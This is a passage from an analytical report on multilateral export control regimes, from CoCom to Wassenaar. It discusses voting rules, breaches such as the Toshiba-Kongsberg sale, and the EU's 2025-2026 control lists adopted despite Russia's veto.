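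When a government refuses a licence for an item in the second tier, it notifies the others, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The notification normally includes the buyer's name, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. For other listed items, governments report only the total number of refusals, twice a year, and the suggested contents of these reports do not include buyers' names. According to GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), these less sensitive items made up over three quarters of the dual-use list. Governments have to report only refusals of sales to non-members, and only when the reasons for refusal are relevant to Wassenaar's aims.

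A denial notification does not oblige other members to refuse. Another member may still approve an essentially identical export, which is called undercutting. If it does so within three years of the refusal, it must inform the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) limits this duty to sensitive and very sensitive items.

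Suppose Canada refuses on 1 March to sell sensitive thermal cameras to an army outside the arrangement. It has until 30 April to notify the other members. Japan receives the same order and approves it on 1 May, knowing that Canada refused. Japan has until 30 June to report its decision, by which time the army may already have the cameras. Both governments have followed the rules. If the cameras were in the first tier only, Japan would not have to report that it had undercut Canada's refusal.

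Twice a year, members also report the licences they grant for second-tier items, but only as totals. US officials told GAO that these reports were too general to reveal undercuts or identify who had received the goods.

The other three regimes, the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, expect a government to consult any member that has refused a similar export before approving its own. The government may still go ahead afterwards, so the member that refused has no veto, but it can explain what it knows about the buyer before the goods leave. GAO pointed out that members of these regimes did not report the licences they approved, so nobody could easily check whether they had consulted. One State Department official replied that the members were "self-policing". Wassenaar's members, by contrast, should eventually learn that another member has approved an export like one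 they refused, but too late to prevent it.

The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) objected to national discretion within CoCom. It argued that letting each government license some listed goods on its own amounted to unilateral control, and recommended a list short enough for the members to review every case together. Five years later, Wassenaar's founders instead applied national discretion to the whole list.

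### Whether removing an item should need unanimity

The 1987 panel accepted that every member should have to agree before CoCom added an item, but called unanimity "an unnecessary obstacle" to removing one. It argued that if a single objection keeps an item on the list, the other members have to pretend to support a control they no longer believe in, and may enforce it laxly. The panel thought that allowing removal without unanimous agreement would make the remaining embargo more credible, but it did not specify how many votes removal should require.

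CoCom shortened its list despite requiring unanimity. By one estimate, compiled from national lists and interviews, the number of embargoed items fell from 285 in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. In June 1990 the members removed thirty entries from the industrial list. Raanan reports that 78 remained. Wassenaar's members also removed entries by consensus in 2025. The CoCom counts are crude, since one entry may cover many products, but they show that large removals were possible.

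CoCom made both of its big reductions to the list, though, when its members felt less threatened, after the Korean War and after the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe. They removed items much more slowly when the technology changed but the threat did not. They argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military before compromising in the 1980s and removing the less powerful ones. Computers went through several generations in that time, so the panel was right that unanimity could make the list badly out of date, even if it rarely made removal impossible.

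The panel had less evidence that blocked removals led to lax enforcement. It asserted that members were already failing to cooperate on some items, but did not name them. A dispute in Wassenaar fifteen years later fits the prediction better. In early 2002 the common list required a licence for computers above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Several members wanted to revise or drop this measure, and the United States resisted. Yet it had exempted much faster computers from its own licensing, and in January it announced it would raise its limit for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Some members accused it of acting unilaterally, and State Department officials worried that others would start removing items from their national lists without waiting for agreement.

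The control had become ineffective, as the panel would have expected, but the government defending it had itself weakened it. Once the objecting government had changed its own policy, the need for unanimity was no great obstacle, and in September the members agreed to raise the common limit to 190,000.

Removal by majority would also have had a drawback that the panel did not discuss. The United States usually wanted more extensive controls than its partners, so they could have outvoted it repeatedly. This corresponds to the case in the five-state example where the default is a full embargo and four of the five votes are enough to lower it to 6. If adding an item still took unanimity, the list would also tend to shrink whether or not the danger decreased, because a mistaken removal would be very hard to reverse. For example, a majority could remove a type of camera that later turned out to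 be dangerous, and a single member could then keep it off the list.

The panel also proposed a "sunset" provision, under which certain entries would lapse at the next review unless the members agreed to renew them. It suggested a review every two years instead of every four. A sunset does not change the number of votes required, but members need those votes to keep an entry rather than to remove it.

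An approaching lapse could sometimes make a control stronger. When new products weakened the five states' control from 4 to 3, State 2 vetoed the repair. But if the entry is about to lapse, the default is 0, as it was before the original agreement, and State 2 will again accept anything up to 4.

It also brings back the original danger, because if renewal takes unanimity, a member that wants no control can end the entry by withholding its consent. The panel suggested the sunset might apply only to goods that governments could already license at national discretion, where losing an entry would matter least.

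## How members weakened or evaded the controls they had agreed

A control can weaken after members have agreed on it. Sometimes the members loosen it together, which is an agreed relaxation. Sometimes a government uses lawful discretion, the freedom that the rules leave it, as when one Wassenaar member approves a sale that another has refused. And sometimes a government or a company commits a breach by doing what the rules forbid. Inspections and penalties can reduce breaches, but only tighter rules can limit lawful discretion. An agreed relaxation may need no remedy if the goods no longer matter to an enemy's army.

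### A shorter list

CoCom's members relaxed their controls most in the 1950s, when they removed entries from the embargo list. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre's estimates of the list's length up to 1976. The figures for 1985 and 1990 come from Raanan.

| Date | Entries on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | first count |
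| November 1951 | 270 | up 184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | up 15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | down 20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | down 95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | up 11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | down 63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | up 43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | down 5 |
| September 1972 | 151 | down 5 |
| March 1976 | 149 | down 2 |
| 1985 | 124 | down 25 |
| June 1990 | 78 | down 46 |

The list lost 95 entries between March and August 1954, soon after the fighting in Korea ended, and another 63 between March and July 1958. Each time it shrank by just over a third.

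The United States wanted the most extensive controls and could have vetoed any of these removals, but it was losing leverage over its allies as its aid to them fell and their trade with Eastern Europe grew. The Battle Act, a 1951 American law, threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist states. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion.

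The United States never ended aid to an ally for selling controlled goods. The president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security, and CoCom's approval of a sale as an exception gave him grounds to do so. In the early years, American officials therefore sometimes agreed to an ally's sale partly to avoid having to punish the ally for it.

In the 1960s, according to Raanan, the United States agreed to shorten the list by dropping many items that the Soviet Union already had, and in return the other members accepted American proposals to control integrated circuits and computers.

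The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the fall in numbers to better relations with the Soviet Union and European pressure for more trade. The effects of the two can't be separated using the figures, which are only a crude measure of how strict the embargo was. The number of entries fell between 1976 and 1985, even though members added robotics, software, some dry docks and chip-making equipment in the early 1980s. Shortening the list can even strengthen the embargo. A 1987 National Academies panel heard from officials in Europe and Asia that the list covered far more than CoCom could police, and concluded that this encouraged both officials and companies to be lax.

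### Open departures

A government that can't get the others to relax a control may stop applying it, as Britain did with controls on trade with China. During the Korean War, CoCom's members had set up a separate China Committee, which for a time restricted trade with China and North Korea more severely than trade with the Soviet Union and its European allies. The gap between the two sets of controls became known as the China differential. Its obvious weakness was that the Soviet Union could buy goods in the West and pass them on to China. In 1957 Britain decided to drop the stricter controls, and the differential ended that year for CoCom as a whole.

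Relaxing the stricter controls required unanimity, so a single member could formally keep them in force indefinitely, but this veto could do little to restrain a government that was prepared to act alone. In the five-state example, State 9 uses the same veto to hold the others to a level of at least 8, but the example assumes that states keep applying a control they dislike. CoCom had no treaty and no penalty for a member that stopped applying a control. Once a large supplier had stopped, the others would only have lost sales to it by continuing.

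The members changed China's treatment again in 1985, this time together. The United States proposed looser technical limits for sales to China than for sales to the Soviet Union, and the other members accepted, according to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991). A few years earlier, West German officials had feared that favouring China over the Soviet Union might break up CoCom. It did not, perhaps because the United States, which usually resisted relaxing controls, had asked for the change.

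CoCom's national interest exception let a government go ahead with an individual sale that CoCom had refused. Governments used it only about a dozen times in thirty years, although members refused 101 requests between 1974 and 1977 alone. The exception may have helped to hold CoCom together, since a government that could make one important sale openly had less reason to abandon a control altogether. But governments rarely used it partly because they had less visible ways to sell.

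### Cases the committee never saw

CoCom could vote only on sales that governments submitted to it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that difficult cases were far more likely never to be submitted than to end in a national interest exception.

Britain's proposal in the 1970s to sell Harrier jets to China shows that a member could go around CoCom. The British government first raised the sale directly with other governments, at the highest political level, instead of asking the committee for an exception. Britain called the jets defensive, but French officials considered the distinction between defensive and offensive planes academic and criticised Britain's eagerness to sell. The sale did not go through, and a government that consults its allies directly still gives them a chance to object, so the case does not show that going around the committee weakened the embargo.

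A French sale of metal-forming presses did more harm. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the case from the side of the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker that applied in 1976 to ship ten such presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could buy similar ones from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French exporters had already shipped such presses and that France had never consulted CoCom. But France would not admit to the sale, so CoCom had no accepted evidence that the presses were available elsewhere. It rejected the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

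Some cases went unsubmitted without any intent to evade the controls. Each government decided for itself whether a product met the technical description of an embargoed item, and the National Academies panel noted that governments often read the same description differently. When the rules were unclear, American firms tended to ask for permission or decline the order, while firms elsewhere were more likely to ship.

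CoCom members generally suspected one another of evading the controls. Other members named France as the most frequent offender, while the French denied it and pointed to Britain. One French spokesman told the Office of Technology Assessment, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter."

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

The best-documented breach of CoCom's rules came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg deceived their own governments and sold the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker in which the electronics group Toshiba held just over half the shares. Kongsberg was an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state.

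A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter, steered by a computer called a numerical controller. Each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the cutter or the metal, and a machine that controls many axes at once can accurately cut the twisted surface of a propeller blade. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes. The four machines in the main sale had nine axes. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes them as two storeys high and able to shape propellers up to 11 metres across. The machines cost about $17 million, and Kongsberg's controllers about $2 million more.

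The deal began in 1979, when a Soviet trade agency approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. The firm found a supplier, Toshiba Machine. The Soviet buyers asked for Kongsberg's controllers by name and insisted on equipment too advanced for Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg to sell them legally. Export control officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so Toshiba Machine sent the order through C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses.

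Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to a power utility in Leningrad. The model did not appear in its sales brochures. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers could steer only two axes. The machines left Japan with two-axis controls, and Kongsberg's employees converted them after delivery to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller, five-axis machines, worth $10.7 million, and called them drilling machines. MITI let these through too.

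Neither country's customs service could check what was inside such a machine, so both governments depended on the exporters' paperwork. The Tokyo District Court found in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) that Japanese officials assumed applications were truthful except in special cases, and that they trusted the big trading house. They also had little time to question applications. According to Wrubel, MITI had 34 inspectors for CoCom's rules and Norway had six licensing officials, while the licensing office of the US Department of Commerce had 488.

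The Norwegian police later established that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most controlled three axes, one more than the rules allowed without special permission, which the company never requested. Wicken doubts that these three-axis systems helped Soviet industry much. Three later orders, for five-axis and nine-axis systems, were more serious.

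Wicken gives three reasons why Kongsberg's staff broke the rules. The computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed every order. It specialised in advanced controllers, which it could not legally sell in its best market. And many European engineers thought CoCom existed to protect American industry. The Christian Science Monitor reported that some Toshiba employees in Japan told investigators they believed other countries were cheating too. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the two camera suppliers, in which each does better by selling, whether or not the other sells. Even a false belief that others are selling can be enough to end restraint.

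#### Discovery and punishment

Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow, knew about the sale. After losing his job he reportedly demanded money to keep quiet, and when he did not get it, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they pieced the sale together from clues, and the two accounts may both be true. In Japan, the people involved destroyed documents and agreed on a false report to MITI. American officials put more pressure on Japan in December 1986 and told Norway of their suspicions in January 1987. The public learned of the case when a Detroit newspaper reported it on 27 April.

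The Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen. The four nine-axis machines had cost over 4 billion yen, but the time limit for prosecuting their export had passed. Prosecutors could charge the company only for sending spare parts and computer programs in the summer of 1984, when Soviet engineers complained about the machines. Two employees received suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. The court considered that they had followed their superiors' instructions and that it would be unfair to punish them alone.

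Other penalties were more severe. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

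#### What the machines did for Soviet submarines

American officials said that the machines had let the Soviet Union make propellers so quiet that the US Navy could no longer hear Soviet submarines from far away. A Pentagon official estimated that Soviet propeller development had gained seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

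Soviet submarines had been getting quieter long before the machines arrived. Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment estimated that many small improvements since the late 1960s had cut noise by 50 percent every three years. The Oscar class, which Norway's chief of defence counted among the quieter new submarines, appeared in 1981, two years before Toshiba Machine's first delivery. Wicken also argues that passive listening equipment mostly picked up noise from a nuclear submarine's machinery, not its propeller. Soviet scientists had published important work on propeller design by 1974. The US Navy's secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on John Walker, an American warrant officer who spied for the Soviet Union for 17 years and revealed how the navy tracked submarines.

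The machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make quiet propellers faster. Skilled workers could finish a propeller by hand, as American yards largely still did, but this was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Norwegian officials, including the director of the defence research establishment, considered this extra production capacity the real military harm. Employees who visited the Baltic yard also said they had seen a propeller with a shape suited to quiet submarines on a milling machine there.

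The evidence therefore suggests that the sale sped up a change already under way rather than causing it. The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security. The Pentagon office that publicised the case was then fighting attempts in Congress to loosen export controls, so it had a reason to stress the damage.

The affair did lead to better enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and planned to more than double its number of inspectors, to 80. Norway proposed extending its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. In January 1988 CoCom's members set up a working group to compare their licensing and enforcement systems, and in June 1990 they promised to meet a common standard by April 1991. By then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, so the standard was never really tested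 against the adversary it was meant for.

### Routes through third countries

A buyer who could not get a machine directly from a CoCom member could order it through a company in a neutral country, which then shipped it on. Wrubel names Sweden, Austria and Switzerland as important routes. These countries also made some of the controlled products.

CoCom's main defence was two documents. Before a member allowed a sale to a neutral country, it could ask for an import certificate, in which the buyer's government usually promised that the goods would not go on to a communist country without its approval. After the sale, it could ask for confirmation that the goods had arrived. But in 1987 the members asked only a handful of outside countries for these documents. Few members investigated buyers before a sale or checked on the goods later. The National Academies panel called the monitoring of exports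 to third countries "the weakest link in the multilateral system".

The United States tried to close the gap on its own by requiring foreign companies to get American permission before re-exporting certain American products, even from an allied country. Its main partners saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty and would not help enforce it. The panel also thought the approach ineffective, because the allies made equally advanced products that American re-export rules didn't cover.

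CoCom's members then approached the neutral and newly industrialising countries together. They asked each one to:

- issue import certificates and confirm deliveries;
- control the re-export of goods from CoCom countries;
- control its own exports of the same kinds of goods;
- help to check on buyers before and after a sale;
- cooperate in enforcement, including in ports and free-trade zones.

The offer was weak because CoCom as a whole neither rewarded countries that agreed nor penalised those that refused. The United States gave easier licensing to some, and by the end of 1990 Austria, Finland, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland had received at least part of the package. Most other members could not match this because they rarely restricted sales of dual-use items to such countries and so had little to relax.

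Nobody has a reliable figure for how much went through third countries. Wrubel cites a magazine report that the Soviet Union had illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of high-technology equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s, but those figures cover every channel.

### Late reports and uneven controls in Wassenaar

Wassenaar lets each member decide which sales to approve, so its members have fewer rules to break than CoCom's had. They have mostly promised to keep each other informed and to apply the same control list. In 2002 GAO studied how well they and the members of the other three regimes kept these promises. It reviewed denial notifications from all four regimes and Wassenaar's reports of approved sales. It also interviewed officials of eight foreign governments and compared how long the United States, Japan and the European Union took to put new controls into law.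 GAO had to request the regimes' documents through the State Department, which delayed many of them for months.

From 1997 to 2001, Wassenaar members submitted only about 36 percent of their denial notifications on time. When a notification is late, another member may undercut the refusal without knowing about it. The chair of one regime told GAO that a one-month delay would give a buyer more than enough time to find another supplier.

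Wassenaar's secretariat objected to the figure, saying that any analysis would be flawed until it finished entering old notifications into a new database, which it expected to do in early 2003. The objection is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage, but it casts less doubt on the claim that reports were often late, because American officials admitted that their government didn't report a refusal until the exporter had appealed or given up the right to appeal. The new electronic system was also likely to make reporting faster, so the figure may describe a problem members were already fixing.

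Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never notified the others that they had refused an export licence, and three countries sent 66 percent of the 951 denial notifications across all four regimes. Some of the governments that sent none may have had no refusals to report. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, quietly discouraged companies from applying for licences that they would probably refuse. This stops the sale but gives other members no warning about the buyer. The United States did not tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals, for buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria. The State Department argued that the reasons for these refusals were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons, but officials at the group's secretariat said the United States should have reported them anyway.

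Some members also took longer than others to adopt agreed changes. The European Union adopted Wassenaar's changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. Argentina joined in 1996 with no controls on dual-use items, and its first such controls took effect in June 2000. During these delays, a buyer could have sought items from a member that had not yet controlled them.

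#### Fast computers and chipmaking machines

A government could keep an item on its control list but exempt some exports of it from licensing, as the 2002 dispute over computers shows. US rules included the common limit of 28,000 MTOPS, or 28 billion theoretical operations a second, but a "license exception" let exporters ship much faster machines to certain countries without applying for a licence. From January 2002 the exception was to cover machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly seven times the common limit.

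That spring, a Japanese company that wanted to sell China a computer rated at 100,000 MTOPS needed a licence if Japan applied the common limit, but an American company selling the same kind of computer did not. The American government could say that it still controlled everything on the list and that it was free to decide how to license those items. The difference lasted until the members raised the common limit that September.

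Sales of chipmaking equipment were harder to see. A separate GAO report from April 2002, on the rapid progress of China's semiconductor industry, found that Wassenaar's reports of approved sales did not show what certain chipmaking machines could do or what the buyer meant to use them for. This made them of little practical use for judging how advanced a country's chip factories had become. A government that refused to sell such a machine to a Chinese factory could not tell from Wassenaar's reports whether another member had sold the factory an equivalent.

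Wassenaar names no target countries, so each government decides for itself whether China is a cause for concern. Two governments that disagree can treat the same machine and the same buyer differently without breaking a rule. More detailed reports would therefore not have stopped the sales.

### What a different voting rule would have changed

| Case | Kind | Would a different voting rule have prevented it? |
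|---|---|---|
| CoCom's list cuts of 1954 and 1958 | Agreed relaxation | No, every member had consented |
| Britain's departure from the China controls | Open departure | A majority could have ended the controls first |
| National interest exceptions | Lawful discretion | Some, if a majority had approved the sale |
| The French presses | Apparent breach | No, France did not submit the sale |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Breach by companies | No |
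| Diversion through neutral countries | Breach by buyers or middlemen | No |
| Late denial notifications | Breach of a promise to report | No |
| The American exception for fast computers | Disputed use of discretion | A majority could have raised the common limit sooner |
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Lawful discretion | Only if members could also vote on each sale |

Japan and Norway had both accepted the two-axis limit, so voting had nothing to do with the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales. Officials in both countries would have refused a licence for a nine-axis machine if they had known what it was. They needed engineers who could examine the machines, and penalties larger than 0.05% of the price. A time limit long enough to prosecute the main offence would also have helped.

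Majority voting might have kept members following the same rule in the disputes over China in 1957 and fast computers in 2002, but only by relaxing the common control earlier. If enough members had agreed with Britain, it could have won a vote instead of acting alone, though the goods would still have reached China. Keeping members to a common rule may still have some value for a body that depends on their trust, because a government that sees others ignoring a rule has less reason to follow it.

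Majority voting could also have strengthened controls indirectly, by improving the rules on information. Wassenaar members tried several times to name particular countries of concern, but failed for lack of consensus. Experts told GAO that Russia had also blocked proposals to add information to denial notifications. Fuller notifications would have made a government less likely to approve a sale without knowing that another had denied it. But even if a majority had named China as a country of concern, a government that disagreed could still have licensed the sale of a chipmaking machine to a Chinese factory. To stop it, members would have needed a say over individual sales, as they had in CoCom.

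## Russia's veto in Wassenaar since 2022 and the controls adopted without it

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used its veto to keep several new kinds of technology off Wassenaar's control list. Many other members have controlled them anyway, at first through separate national lists. The United States then made trade easier for countries whose lists matched its own, and in 2025 the European Union put the blocked items on a common list for all 27 member states.

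### What Russia blocked and what still passed

In June 2026 SIPRI wrote that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. The disputed proposals concern quantum computers, advanced chips, chipmaking machines and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, attributes such failures to a Russian veto. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) also cites Russia's behaviour as the reason the regimes made few changes in 2024.

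Wassenaar members have agreed on some new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) goes too far in saying that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) mentions new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of submarine motor. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) includes equipment for making certain electronic components among that year's additions. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records the addition of sub-orbital spacecraft and the technology for making metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions updates, clarifications and removals, but no new controls.

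Russia did not block every new control, even in the disputed fields. It accepted one on the technology for making 3D printing powders, but other governments had to control 3D printers without Wassenaar's agreement.

Wassenaar's members keep their deliberations confidential. Each year they publish their control list and a two-page statement, but not the failed proposals or the names of those who objected. Outsiders mostly have to infer what Russia blocked from what other governments later controlled on their own.

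This evidence cannot show that Russia was the only objector, because another government with doubts could have stayed silent and let Russia take the blame. The governments that later adopted the controls evidently accepted them, but some members other than Russia did not adopt them. The positions of India, Türkiye and South Africa, for example, are not public.

Some proposals would have been slow to pass even without Russia. Because of the pandemic, the Plenary did not meet between 2019 and late 2022, and SIPRI notes that negotiating an addition often takes a long time even when nobody vetoes it. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in late 2024, says it can take up to three years. If a government proposed a control on quantum computers in 2022, ordinary delay could therefore explain its absence from the list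 in 2024.

### Why the others cannot expel Russia

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and because it decides by consensus, the 41 other members would need Russia's agreement to remove it. Russia also has reasons to stay. According to CSIS, it values the status of membership and wants to make sure the arrangement is not directed against it.

CSIS warns that even trying to expel Russia might alienate other members, turning "Wassenaar minus one", the usual name for the regime without Russia, into a regime missing several members. CSIS found few precedents in other organisations. One is from Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016 over human rights.

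Russia may also be keeping new members out. Montenegro, a NATO member, began trying to join about ten years ago and believes it meets all the formal conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a story that originated with Radio Free Europe, quotes a Montenegrin government document according to which Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to questions. The European Commission reported that one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked Albania's entry.

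The claim that Russia vetoed Montenegro's application is plausible but relies on Montenegro's own account. In statements from 2022 to 2025, the chair said only that members "reviewed the progress of current membership applications", which fits a Russian veto but also fits other causes of delay. Montenegro had been trying to join for several years before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the war cannot explain the whole wait. However, Montenegro's relations with Russia were tense long before the war, partly because Montenegro was joining NATO.

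The dispute has little effect on what Montenegro controls, since its laws already refer to Wassenaar's lists. Montenegro mainly lacks access to members' confidential information and a vote on changes to the lists. The consensus rule that would let Russia exclude Montenegro also lets any member veto China's admission. China's application stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation.

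### National lists and the American exemption

Governments could still control more than the common list requires, and the Netherlands and Spain did so early. According to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023), their 2023 national lists included some equipment for producing chips or quantum computers. Many more governments followed in 2024. The table gives the main steps, including the later ones by the EU and Britain.

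| Date | Government | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced chips |
| 11 March 2024 | Britain | Quantum computing, chips, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced chips |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, chips |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
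| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, chips, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | A common list covering all four fields |
| 16 December 2025 | Britain | Entries similar to the EU's |
| 20 November 2026 | European Union | A second round of additions |
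| 1 December 2026 (planned) | Britain | Further controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and special materials |

These governments had discussed the technologies in Wassenaar, so their lists were similar, but no rule required them to match. The American rule of 6 September 2024 gave governments a reason to make them match, because it combined new controls with a licence exception for countries that have equivalent controls.

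Suppose an American company has orders for the same quantum computer from two friendly countries. Country A has adopted a control equivalent to the American one, so the company can ship without a licence. The United States exempts A because A will now check any attempt to send the computer on to a third country. Country B has not adopted the control, so the company has to apply for a licence and wait, which puts B's laboratories at a disadvantage until their government adopts it.

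At the time of the CSIS study, the exception covered 24 technologies. Eleven countries were eligible (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not all for every technology. Thea Rozman Kendler, the American official in charge of export administration, said the aim was to develop controls "alongside like-minded partners".

Russia could not block this scheme because it involved no common vote. The United States alone decided whose controls were equivalent, and each partner decided for itself whether to adopt them. The rule also partly solves the problem in the game with two camera suppliers, where a supplier that stays out can take the sales that others give up. A country that stays out of the American scheme still gains those sales, but it gets American technology more slowly. This delay may not be enough to persuade a country whose manufacturers sell heavily to China.

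CSIS also cautioned that the scheme works only if the United States and its partners know which companies, in which countries, can make the technology. If they overlook an important supplier, a buyer can turn to it. And if partners decline to adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to rules that reach beyond its borders, such as those it used to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei with certain products made with American technology. Its partners in CoCom had refused to help enforce an earlier rule of this kind.

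### How the EU adopted a common list

National lists created a problem inside the EU, where goods mostly move between countries without a licence. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice-president for trade, pointed out that a company could move an item from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. A company could avoid France's control on quantum computers, for example, by exporting them from a member state that had no such control.

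Annex I of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a common control list that binds every member state. The Commission can amend the list itself by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (representing the member governments) objects within two months. The Commission normally uses this power to copy decisions from the four regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had no Wassenaar decision to copy for any entry that Russia blocked there.

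In a January 2024 policy paper, the Commission asked for a way to add items that one or more members of a regime had blocked but the others supported. That May, EU ministers discussed a separate legal act for adding new items temporarily. The Commission eventually used the existing regulation instead, which its paper had already identified as a possible route.

Article 17(1) of the regulation allows the Commission to amend the list "in conformity with" the obligations and commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. It does not state that the regime as a whole must have adopted them too. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these as commitments under the article and adopted a new list on 8 September. It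 acknowledged in its memorandum that some of the items had not yet been added to Wassenaar's own list.

This is a generous reading of the article. "Accepted as members" could equally mean commitments that a regime's members have made to each other, and Russia had prevented any such commitment. Cyprus also belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so only 26 of the 27 EU governments could accept anything as Wassenaar members. But the Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the Commission published the regulation after that period ended. It took effect on 15 November 2025, as ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains.

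The new list covered quantum computers and the equipment needed to cool and test their components. It also covered certain advanced chips, metal 3D printers, and several kinds of chipmaking machine, including those for atomic layer deposition (coating a chip with films about one atom thick), etching, and lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). Some additions, such as machines for assembling peptides (the short chains from which proteins are built), had little to do with these disputes.

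Unlike a Wassenaar entry, the EU regulation applied directly in all 27 member states on the same day. For the items it covered, this closed the route Dombrovskis had described. Licensing can still differ between member states because each one decides on its own exporters' applications.

Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, presented the change as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. The EU stopped waiting for Wassenaar but still needed unanimity among its own members. The Commission relied on commitments that all 27 governments had accepted, and any one of them could have held back. In the camera example, five states acting without the sixth can adopt a control as high as 4, but State 2 still keeps them from going higher. The EU list may likewise be weaker than some members wanted, though nobody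 outside the talks can tell how much they gave up to win over the most reluctant government.

### The additions of late 2026

The Commission used the same method the following year. It announced the new list on 14 September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported, and published it on 19 November as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect the next day.

*Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB, lists the main additions to the EU's control list. Several concern chipmaking, including equipment for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for making the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits. Others cover more types of advanced chip, 3D printers for energetic materials such as explosives and propellants, and technology for developing the compressors in gas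 turbine engines. Adding such controls began as a response to one blockage and is now part of the EU's yearly update. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026), the European Commission argued for extending its power to amend the list for another five years.

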